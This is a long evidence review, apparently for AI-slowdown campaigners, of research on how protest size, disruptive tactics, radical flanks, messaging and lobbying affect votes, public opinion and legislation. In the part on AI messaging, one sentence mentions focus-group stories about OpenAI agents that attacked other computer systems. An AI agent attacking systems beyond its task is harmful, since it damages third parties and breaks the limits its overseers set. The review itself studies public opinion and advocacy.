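Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* studied the same march but compared places by their distance from the protests instead of their weather. More conservative women entered Republican primaries near a march, which may have been a backlash, but they did not win seats. Democratic women gained seats regardless of how close they were to a march. In another version of the study, Moresi reports no evidence that the march changed women's chances of election. Distance is a weaker substitute for random assignment than rain, because places near a march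 differ from remote ones in many ways. This difference in method may explain why the two studies disagree about whether the march helped women get elected.

The effect of Black Lives Matter is harder still to measure because protests continued for weeks after police killed George Floyd in May 2020, so there was no single day of rain to study. Klein Teeselink and Melios (2022), in *Weather to Protest*, used rain over the main protest period and found a shift towards the Democrats in that year's presidential election. In the published version, they report that the protests set off a conservative backlash at first and helped the Democrats only later. A second method, which compared how votes changed in counties with and without protests, gave a Democratic gain of 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact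 on US* (2025).

The placebo tests undermine the rainfall result. The researchers tried nine periods, and in six of them rain appeared to have a statistically significant effect on the election. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, almost a month before Floyd's death, had nearly as large an apparent effect as rain during the protests. The researchers suggest that places with a wet spring tend to have a wet early summer too, so April's rain is partly a proxy for June's. Dickens doubts this, because the Tea Party and Earth Day placebo tests show no such pattern, and he leaves the study out of his main estimate. Rain may also be a poor predictor of where these protests happened. In *Can the Black Lives Matter Movement Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2023), a study of donations to medical fundraisers, the link between rain and protests was strong under some measures of rainfall and insignificant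 under others.

In their study of the Black Lives Matter protests, Klein Teeselink and Melios adjusted for the tendency of neighbouring counties to vote alike. They found that without this adjustment, the estimated effect on votes was three times too large. If the same is true of the Tea Party protests, 12.6 votes per protester is a considerable overestimate. Dickens replies that the adjustment also removes real effects, since a protest in one county may change minds in the next.

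### Violent and nonviolent protest in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protest from 1960 to 1972 in *Agenda Seeding* (2020). To measure the effect of violence, he used rain in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. White voters in places with more violence turned away from the Democrats that November. One estimate in the paper's appendix, which Dickens uses, puts the loss at 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. (An estimate has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.)

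Wasow compared counties near nonviolent protests with similar counties elsewhere, and found that the Democrats did about 1.6 to 2.5 points better near the protests. That comparison has the Albion problem, because activists may have protested where opinion was already moving their way. So Wasow has better evidence that violence backfired than that nonviolence worked. Laboratory studies also tend to find that violence reduces support for a movement. But nobody planned the riots of April 1968 as a way to win votes, so we may learn little from their effect about a campaign that breaks windows on purpose.

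### Pooling the results

Dickens combined what he considered the best of this evidence into a single estimate. He had donated to PauseAI US in 2024, and says openly that he would prefer to find that protests work. His main estimate is that when an extra 1% of the local population protests, their side's share of the vote rises by 11.95 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.00. (This is close to the Tea Party's 12.59 by coincidence. That figure counts votes, while this one is about shares of the vote.)

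The estimate combines only two studies, one on the Tea Party (18.8 points) and one on the Women's March (9.6 points). Two studies are far too few to show how much protests differ or how often they backfire. Dickens also tested how unpublished null results would change the estimate. For each real study, he added a hypothetical one that was equally precise and found no effect. Adding these two studies lowered the estimate to 6.43 with a standard error of 4.01, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Nobody knows whether such unpublished studies exist.

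Dickens is about 75% confident in the pooled results themselves, but still 90% confident that protests work in some contexts, partly because of other, weaker evidence. All the protests he reviewed were large, American and nationwide. Some evidence comes from abroad. *From the Street to the Polls* (Casanueva, 2024) studied the marches of Spain's 15M movement, where bad weather, including extreme heat, halved attendance, and found that bigger marches led to more left-wing and anti-corruption votes. But those marches were also part of a mass national movement. Researchers rarely study forgotten protests. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit, reports that four movements shifted voting by about 1 to 6 percentage points, but it deliberately chose unusually influential movements and believes that most protest movements achieve little.

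### Applying the numbers to AI marches

If each marcher produced 12.59 votes, a 400-person march against frontier AI would produce 5,036 votes, enough to decide a close House race. The table shows how much that total depends on the estimate of votes per marcher.

| Basis for the estimate | Votes per protester | Votes from 400 marchers |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, main estimate | 12.6 | 5,000 |
| Tea Party, bottom of the 95% range | 4.3 | 1,700 |
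| Tea Party, top of the 95% range | 20.8 | 8,300 |
| Tea Party, national total divided by national attendance | 7 | 2,900 |
| Women's March | 3 | 1,200 |

The fourth row is based on the Tea Party study's national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes, which is only about seven votes for each protester the study counted.

There are good reasons not to expect an AI march to produce even the lowest of these totals, which would be a remarkable result for one afternoon. The Tea Party's supporters had an obvious way to vote, since the movement mostly backed Republicans. Someone who leaves an AI march wanting a moratorium may find that neither candidate supports one, or that both say they favour safety. Any extra votes might then split evenly between the parties, which would do little for the cause.

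The Tea Party also held its rallies in hundreds of counties on the same day, with national publicity, and local groups spent the next 18 months recruiting and raising money. The figure of 12.6 votes includes the effects of that work. A single AI march is far smaller than the Tea Party's combined rallies and may have no local groups to follow it up. The marchers may also live where they have little influence over who is elected to Congress. Protesters go to San Francisco and London because AI companies have offices there, but extra votes in San Francisco are unlikely to change who represents it, and Londoners have no vote for Congress.

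The result may also not hold for larger changes in turnout. In a county of 100,000 people, rain kept about 82 people away from the Tea Party rallies, so the study measures the effect of gaining or losing roughly that many people. The 400th marcher may add much less than the 80th. The Tea Party was also already under way, so the study can't show the effect of 400 people marching for a cause with no local following.

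A young movement might do better than this suggests. Many Tea Party activists first got involved at the 2009 rallies, and if early protests matter mainly because they recruit organisers, the first AI marches could have effects that don't show up at the next election. Earth Day also suggests that a cause can gain lasting support without belonging to a party. But the difference in carbon monoxide between rainy and dry places only became clear in the mid-1970s, several years after Earth Day, and a slowdown that took that long would come too late for many of the people who want one.

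Finally, protest could change votes without slowing frontier AI. The closest any of these studies comes to measuring policy is the Tea Party study's finding of one extra conservative vote in 24, and Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless. None of the studies measures whether a company changed what it built.

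## Survey experiments on disruptive protest and radical groups

Rain changes how many people come to a protest, but not what they planned to do there, so the rainfall studies are a better guide to the size of protests than to tactics. Campaigners often disagree about whether to march, block a road or damage property. Researchers usually compare such tactics with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read about different kinds of protest and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the text.

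The drawback is that these experiments are less realistic. Participants read a few paragraphs, often about an invented group, and answer within minutes. A real blockade makes some people late for work, and most others hear about it through news reports that may be hostile.

### Contrast and assimilation

Suppose one climate group holds marches and another, the movement's radical flank, smashes an oil company's windows. The window-smashers might help the marchers by making them look reasonable in comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. They might also hurt the marchers through assimilation, in which people see both groups as the same sort of activist and come to dislike the marchers too. Both effects could occur at once in different people, in which case a survey measures only the net effect.

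Neither mechanism helps the radicals themselves. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg and colleagues ran three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. But these tactics also attract publicity, while milder protests can go unnoticed. Researchers call this trade-off the activist's dilemma. Michael Trazzi described one side of it when he complained that a small AI demonstration was too easy to ignore.

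In a movement with a radical flank, the radical group could attract publicity while a more moderate group gains support. This works only if the contrast with the radicals helps the moderates more than being associated with them hurts.

### An experiment in which radicals helped

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the second, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. The researchers varied its agenda and tactics separately. It aimed either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description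 of another group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

Average support for Global Warming Warning was 73.2 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69.3 among those who had read about peaceful marchers. This is a small difference, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each set, the one who had read about the stone-throwers would be more supportive about 54% of the time. People who had read about the stone-throwers also thought Global Warming Warning's tactics were less radical, and were more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. The first experiment, on animal rights, found an effect of the same size when the radical group threw blood and entrails on streets and meat trucks. Participants' political party made no difference in either experiment.

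In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, while support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. The radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. A movement might still accept that loss if the moderates can do more with public support than the radicals can, for example because lawmakers will meet them.

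Radical tactics increased support for the moderates, but a radical agenda did not. Some campaigners make large demands in the hope that smaller ones will look modest. On this evidence, PauseAI US won't make an audit requirement look more reasonable just by politely asking for a worldwide halt. However, participants in the climate experiment rated the two agendas only 26 points apart in how radical they were, compared with 46 points for the two sets of tactics, so a more extreme demand might have had some effect.

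Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because people read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who hears about a riot in March and a petition in June may remember only that activists cause trouble. Opponents can also try to link the moderates to the radicals, which nobody did in the experiments. And since every participant read about two groups, the results can't show whether the moderates would have done better or worse if people had read about them alone.

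### Experiments with other results

A much larger experiment contradicts these findings. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. It compared a control group with participants who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger falls for more extreme protests. Support for a more moderate group did not rise.

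The two studies disagree about the effect on support for the cause as well as on support for moderate groups. Simpson and colleagues, unlike the French experiment, found no harm to support for climate policy. French people may react differently, or the results may depend on how each study described the moderate group. The French experiment deserves more weight on the flank effect because it was larger, but it isn't conclusive.

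The two studies in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) had different results. In the first, 485 people read a fake newspaper article about protests against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. When a second group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the peaceful group averaged 4.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found. In the second study, 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank lowered support for the radicals but did not raise it for the moderates. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

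Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the first study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). Kane's sample had fewer women and fewer conservatives than the original, which might explain the difference. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the original effect, so the result is a good reason to doubt that a radical flank helps moderates by as much as half a standard deviation. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, because a study would need about 1,600 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations.

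Disruptive protest may also reduce support for the activists while increasing concern for their cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in the UK. Some participants read about a rally with placards, and others read about activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. In both studies, participants who read about the extreme tactics supported the activists less. But in the UK study, they were also more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it.

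Nylund and colleagues expected people to be more tolerant of a protest at a fossil fuel company's headquarters than of one at a shop, but the target made no difference. AI campaigners therefore can't assume that the public will be more tolerant of disruption because it takes place at an AI company. The researchers suggest that participants may not have thought the fossil fuel company especially responsible for climate change, and people may see AI companies differently.

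The table sets these results side by side. A dash means that the study did not test or report the outcome.

| Study | People | Disruptive group | Moderate group | Wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 | Less support | More support | No clear change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Less support | No clear change | Less support |
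| Dasch and colleagues, first study | 485 | – | More support | – |
| Dasch and colleagues, second study | 455 | Less support | No reported gain | – |
| Kane | 127 | – | No clear change | – |
| Nylund and colleagues, British study | 511 | Less support | – | More concern |

The one consistent finding is that extreme tactics make the group that uses them less popular.

Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* tested real news coverage, which is more realistic than a researcher's summary. Researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years. They drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards the most widely read, and showed each article to 26 people, including any hostile language the newspaper had used. Compared with 649 people who read nothing, the 2,573 readers treated the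 environment as a more prominent issue, and most of the other effects were also positive. But because the study didn't compare these articles with other coverage, a report of a quiet march might have worked just as well, though newspapers might not have printed one.

What people say about their own reactions is a poor substitute for experiments. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, an American study, 46% of respondents said such protests lowered their support for tackling climate change, and only 13% said the protests raised it. But reminding people of the protests did not change their beliefs about human-caused climate change. These findings don't strictly conflict, since someone can believe in climate change and still oppose acting on it, but they suggest that people can be annoyed by protesters without changing their other opinions.

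### The Just Stop Oil motorway blockade

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov, a polling company, survey 1,741 people just before the protest. Of these, 1,415 answered again in the ten days after it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in a scientific journal in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

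Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between the surveys. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. A contrast effect would produce this pattern, and the surveys concerned real groups and a real blockade.

The blockade probably doesn't explain the whole rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, which is about a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support, even if awareness caused all the extra support associated with it. The United Nations climate summit, COP27, took place during the same fortnight and may explain some of the rest.

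The summit could also explain the link itself, because people who followed climate news closely would have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that if climate news in general were responsible, support for climate policies should have grown along with awareness of Just Stop Oil, and it did not. This is a reasonable argument, but the same finding means the blockade may have helped Friends of the Earth without helping the policies it wants.

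There were also weak signs of polarisation, which could be due to chance. As people learned more about Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth became slightly keener on climate policies, and those who didn't became slightly less keen. Asking about both groups in the same survey may have sharpened the contrast between them, as in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. Social Change Lab had also polled the public around Just Stop Oil's protests that April, which mostly targeted oil depots, and found no loss of support for climate policies.

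### Radical flanks in earlier movements

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he found that white donors gave more to moderate groups, such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), as Black activism became more radical. Donations are better evidence than survey answers in one respect, because they cost the donor money.

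It is hard to tell what caused what, because moderates may have attracted money through their own successes, and rivals may then have turned radical to stand out. Haines's finding also concerns donors, not the whole public, so it is compatible with Wasow's finding that the 1968 riots reduced the Democrats' share of white votes. The people who donated to the NAACP were probably not the people who changed their vote. Who counts as radical also depends on the comparison. In Social Change Lab's summary of Haines, the radicals include Martin Luther King Jr.'s organisation.

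The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries that tried to bring down a government or win independence. They found that having an armed group fighting for the same cause had no general effect on a campaign's success. Nonviolent protests tended to be smaller when there was also an armed group, which lowered the chances of success. Chenoweth and Schock also warned, as quoted by Simpson and colleagues, that research on radical flanks "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context". Famous movements that won usually had radicals somewhere, so it is easy to find cases where radicals seem to have helped.

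Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarises Chamberlain and Madsen's (2025) review of research on radical flanks and public attitudes. In most of the studies, radicals changed support for moderates, often increasing it, but violence made harm more likely. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, but people need to find the radicals' concerns understandable and feel that they haven't crossed a moral line. The large share of studies that found some effect may partly reflect publication bias, since null results are harder to publish.

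The tactics people consider immoral vary from place to place. Hendrik Meyer, who studies coverage of climate protest in Germany, suggests that blocking roads there may offend people much as violence does elsewhere, because Germans are so attached to their cars. Meyer and colleagues also found that German media covered Last Generation, a group known for its road blockades, mainly in terms of extremism and crime. The media gave more coverage to the demands of the school strikers of Fridays for Future, so radical groups can get publicity without drawing much attention to their cause.

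### What scholars of protest think

Social Change Lab also surveyed 120 academics who study social movements, and 69% rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as quite or very important to a movement's success, a higher share than for any other tactic or strategy listed. By contrast, in a YouGov poll, 78% of Britons said disruptive protest hinders a cause.

The academics were more divided than the first figure suggests. About 45% agreed that disruptive climate protests backfire, harming the cause overall. The two answers are consistent if some kinds of disruption work and others don't, and most preferred protests against the institutions responsible for the harm. They also expected the effect of disruption to depend on the issue. For a cause like climate change, with high awareness and high support, 69% expected disruption to be effective, but only 48% expected it to be at least somewhat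 effective for animal advocacy, and 42% expected it to be ineffective.

Social Change Lab's survey collected informed opinion from a non-random sample. The group contacted about 100 scholars whose work it admired or who edited leading journals, and just over half replied. It also asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. People who spend their careers studying movements may also be inclined to think movements matter.

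### Messages and polls about AI

There seems to be no published experiment on how people react to disruptive protest against AI companies. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, Social Change Lab wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Anyone predicting the effect of a radical AI group therefore has to extrapolate, mostly from climate protest.

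Extrapolating to AI is risky. After the M25 blockade, 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was also well known. AI campaign groups are probably much less well known, and people can't contrast two groups if they have never heard of either. Social Change Lab suspects that the flank effect works best in large movements whose radicals and moderates are easy to tell apart. Moderates may also try to make the distinction clear, as PauseAI and Stop AI did when both condemned violence after a threat against OpenAI's offices. Simpson and colleagues didn't test whether such statements help.

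Researchers have studied what to say about AI more than how to protest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster) ranked last.

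This method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so a message could come last and still work well. Everyone in the survey received a message, so the study can't show whether any of them made people more willing to act. The paper argues for talking less about extinction, and the people who wrote it work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. But its explanation is plausible: people avoid thinking about death, and find it hard to picture a danger nobody has experienced.

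A British experiment found a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI. On the study's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The American test had no environmental messages, so jobs faced less competition. By the end of the British study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than picking a favourite message.

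The answer also depends on whether researchers measure how threatening people find AI or whether they will sign something, since an issue can increase the first without the second. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

Campaigners may not have to choose a single theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. The most effective story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the OpenAI agents that had attacked other computer systems, and finally discussed catastrophe. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people, which the forum essay cites, reading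 about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

Popular themes can attract people to a campaign to slow frontier AI who would settle for something else. Someone who joins because of jobs, for example, may be satisfied with retraining or redundancy pay. Extinction is a poor recruiting message, but it is the most direct argument for a moratorium.

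Polls suggest that a slowdown itself is popular. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults said in late September that AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, and only 8% of all adults said development was too slow. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a moratorium. All three polls came out within a month of Amodei's essay, when the idea was in the news, so support may not stay this high.

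Messages about extinction do badly in tests, even though 73% of people worry about human survival. These results are compatible because the poll measured whether people were concerned, while the tests measured what would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on a survey of five countries, found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to choose. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

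### From stated support to policy and companies

Most of these studies measure opinions on a scale minutes after participants read a text, and few show whether the change lasted a week. A small gain in support for a moderate group might matter if the group could turn it into members, money or votes, but expressing support in a survey takes almost no effort. Signing a petition takes little more, so in Kollman's theory it is a weak signal to legislators. *Do Words Matter* (2026) goes further by linking people's opinions of climate activists to costly support for climate action, but the link is only a correlation.

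Companies are even harder to influence through public opinion. In Luders's model, public approval of a moderate group pressures an AI company to concede only if customers leave, staff resign or officials act. Disruption can also win concessions from people it hasn't persuaded, as the Birmingham boycott did. So a blockade that annoys most of the public might still win a concession, as long as the anger doesn't lead officials to side with the company.

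A radical flank might have its main effect in those negotiations. Executives who fear the next blockade may prefer to deal with a calmer group, whatever the public thinks of either. These experiments can't test that, because their participants were students and members of the public, not the few executives who decide when an AI company trains its next model.

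## Field experiments and long-run studies of lobbying

Legislators are easier to experiment on than company executives because dozens of them vote on the same bill. A group that plans to contact only some of them can choose those at random, and researchers can then compare their votes with those of the rest. These field experiments are more realistic than surveys because the legislators make real decisions, usually without knowing they are in a study. But each experiment tests a small piece of lobbying, such as an email or a single meeting, while professional lobbyists may work on the same people for years. Studies that follow issues over several years come closer to professional lobbying, but the lobbying in them isn't randomly assigned.

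### Who gets a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether political donors get better access, using a campaign by the liberal group CREDO Action. In the summer of 2013, the group wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It emailed 191 offices, all from one party and none yet backing the bill, and asked each to meet about a dozen local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. A randomly chosen third of the emails called these supporters "local campaign donors", while the rest called them "local constituents".

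About half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, but the donors met more powerful people. They met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for constituents. Including the next most senior staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. These are large differences for a change of a few words, though the first difference rests on only 11 meetings. The emails didn't claim that anyone had donated to the member in question, so some offices may have been hoping for future donations.

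Better access may not have changed policy. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show whether the meetings mattered. The proportions were equal in the two groups, and several of the cosponsors' offices had never replied to the emails.

Earlier laboratory experiments had different results. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the education campaign group 50CAN, describes two by Michelle Chin and colleagues in which congressional staff filled in a mock diary. The staff favoured constituents over people from political action committees, which collect campaign donations. But they knew they were in a study and may have chosen as they thought they should. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to American municipalities and found no evidence that donors did better. However,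 officials are legally required to answer records requests, while they can choose whether to grant a meeting.

Volunteers who lobby for an AI slowdown will mostly request meetings as constituents, so they will probably meet junior staff. AI executives and investors can more easily request meetings as donors.

### When constituents write or call

Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher, worked with a coalition for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire to test how emails affect legislators' votes. The coalition asked supporters to email their state legislators, and its software directed them to a randomly chosen group of the 120 in the study. Bergan estimates in The Conversation's *Contacting your legislator?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. The legislators who were emailed got only about three messages each, according to *Writing your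 representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay.

The effect is less surprising given that each of these legislators represents only about 3,000 people. The estimate is also imprecise. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error could be up to 18 points either way, so the true effect may be far smaller.

Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment by telephone in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill, and connected supporters directly to their legislator. Some of the state's 148 legislators got no calls, and the others each got about 22, 33 or 65. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the calls made legislators 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect did not detectably depend on their party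 or on how safe their seats were.

The effect also did not depend on the number of calls. This counts somewhat against Kollman's theory of outside lobbying, in which 65 calls should be a stronger signal of public support than 22, but the experiment was too small to compare the three groups reliably. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few constituents on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough.

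A New Mexico experiment fits Kollman's theory better. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals, then gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. The other legislators' votes had almost no correlation with local support for the spending, 50CAN reports. A campaign that tells legislators what their voters think can therefore lose votes in districts where its cause is unpopular.

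Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on issues that are well publicised or divide the parties. An obscure AI bill in a state legislature may resemble the anti-bullying bill, but a proposal to halt frontier AI would get far more attention.

Congress is also harder to reach. Three emails to a New Hampshire legislator is one per thousand constituents. At that rate, a member of the US House, who represents about 760,000 people, would get 760 emails. *Writing your representatives* guesses that members of Congress now receive perhaps 3,000 contacts a week. The essay estimates that about 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress. Nobody has tested its assumption that the state results scale with population, apart from a twofold allowance for the extra attention Congress gets.

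Legislators also ignore much of what they receive. Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'* describes John Cluverius's finding that the number of messages had no effect on legislators' response, which he attributed to how easy messages have become to send. Personal letters may do better. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, reports that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender had personal experience of substance use. In an experiment by Bergan and two colleagues, local officials thought less of a letter writer who disagreed with them, but citing a study made the writer seem better informed. Neither experiment measured votes.

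### When lobbyists supply the information

Experiments with lobbyists have been less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In each, a lobbyist who knew the legislature well was working on real bills.

In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in person in a Southern state. He was assigned 24 legislators and met 22 of them. He was due to brief each one on four bills chosen at random from 16. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to explain, compared with 16.3% in the control group. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a Northeastern state sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any did, and those who got the research were no more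 likely to. Lobbying the same legislators two years in a row didn't help either.

The table compares these experiments with the earlier ones. The effects for the Southern and Northeastern states are adjusted for differences between bills, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Place and year | Legislators | Treatment | Outcome | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 2013 | 191 | Visitors described as donors | Meeting with the member or chief of staff | +10.1 |
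| New Hampshire, study published 2009 | 120 | About three constituent emails | Votes on smoke-free workplaces | +20 |
| Michigan, 2011 | 148 | Constituent phone calls | Vote on anti-bullying bill | +11 to 12 |
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | Briefing by a citizen lobbyist | Cosponsorship | −1.2 |
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | Briefing by a legislative staffer | Cosponsorship | +4.0 |
| Northeastern state, 2016 | 210 | Emailed research | Tweets of support | −1.4 |
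| Northeastern state, 2017 | 206 | Emailed and posted research | Tweets of support | −0.9 |
| Northeastern state, 2018 | 196 | Email from a trade association's president | Tweets of support | 0 |

The samples in the first three experiments were large enough to show that an effect as big as Michigan's is very unlikely. In each, the 95% range for the lobbyist's effect ends at about 3 points or lower.

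In the Southern state, some legislators got the same information from a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The staffer happened to explain more of the bills that were popular anyway, and adjusting for this cuts the effect from about 10 points to 4 (standard error 3.1). Still, an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found an increase of about 5 points.

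Other experiments suggest that who does the lobbying and where they do it both matter. Camp and colleagues describe one by Alan Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not win legislators' support, though some evidence suggested that calls from constituents did. In another, by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbying raised legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took a legislator's staffer to dinner instead of talking in the capitol.

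Legislators can learn something about voters from a constituent's call, while a lobbyist's briefing is about the bill, and they know which side the lobbyist is on. The briefings were also a test of persuasion, not of the help for existing allies that the subsidy theory describes, which might not add any cosponsors.

The lobbyists thought some legislators mattered more than others. The first experiment in the Northeast excluded a few party leaders because the lobbyist couldn't risk leaving any of them in the control group. The 2018 experiment also left out important committee leaders. The bills were mostly in final form by then, so the experiments couldn't measure what lobbyists achieve by helping to draft them.

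### Getting a bill onto the agenda

Lobbying may have more effect on which bills reach a vote than on how legislators vote. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require interest groups to report which bills they lobby on and which side they take, information that Congress doesn't collect. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used these records and found that lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when groups lobbied against it. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda, but it didn't seem to win votes on the committees handling them.

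This study was observational. Groups choose which bills to fight and may prefer those that already look weak, which would make their lobbying seem more powerful than it is. But the findings fit well with those of Camp and colleagues, who found no effect on bills already moving through the legislature. If a committee chair never schedules a bill to slow AI, the other members' opinions of it hardly matter.

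### Ninety-eight issues over four years

The largest study of lobbying in Washington reached a similar conclusion about how hard it is to change policy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose 98 issues at random from those lobbyists were working on, which avoids the usual bias towards well-known disputes. They interviewed more than 300 people who had worked to change or preserve policies between 1999 and 2002. They also gathered information on 2,221 major players, including budgets and campaign contributions, and read 20,000 lobbying reports, according to UNC Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine. They followed each issue for four years to see who won.

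Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Leech and Pfaff revisited the study in a later paper and repeated its finding that the richest groups were usually not the most likely to win.

Money could still matter a great deal. Existing policy already reflects earlier contests that richer groups tended to win, so they often only have to defend what they have. Rich and poor groups also work on the same side, and spending by opposing sides may cancel out. A review published by the Cato Institute notes the book's further finding that money assures a group a place in Washington politics even if it doesn't bring victory. Poor people's concerns rarely reach the congressional agenda, so a study of issues that lobbyists were already working on would have missed them.

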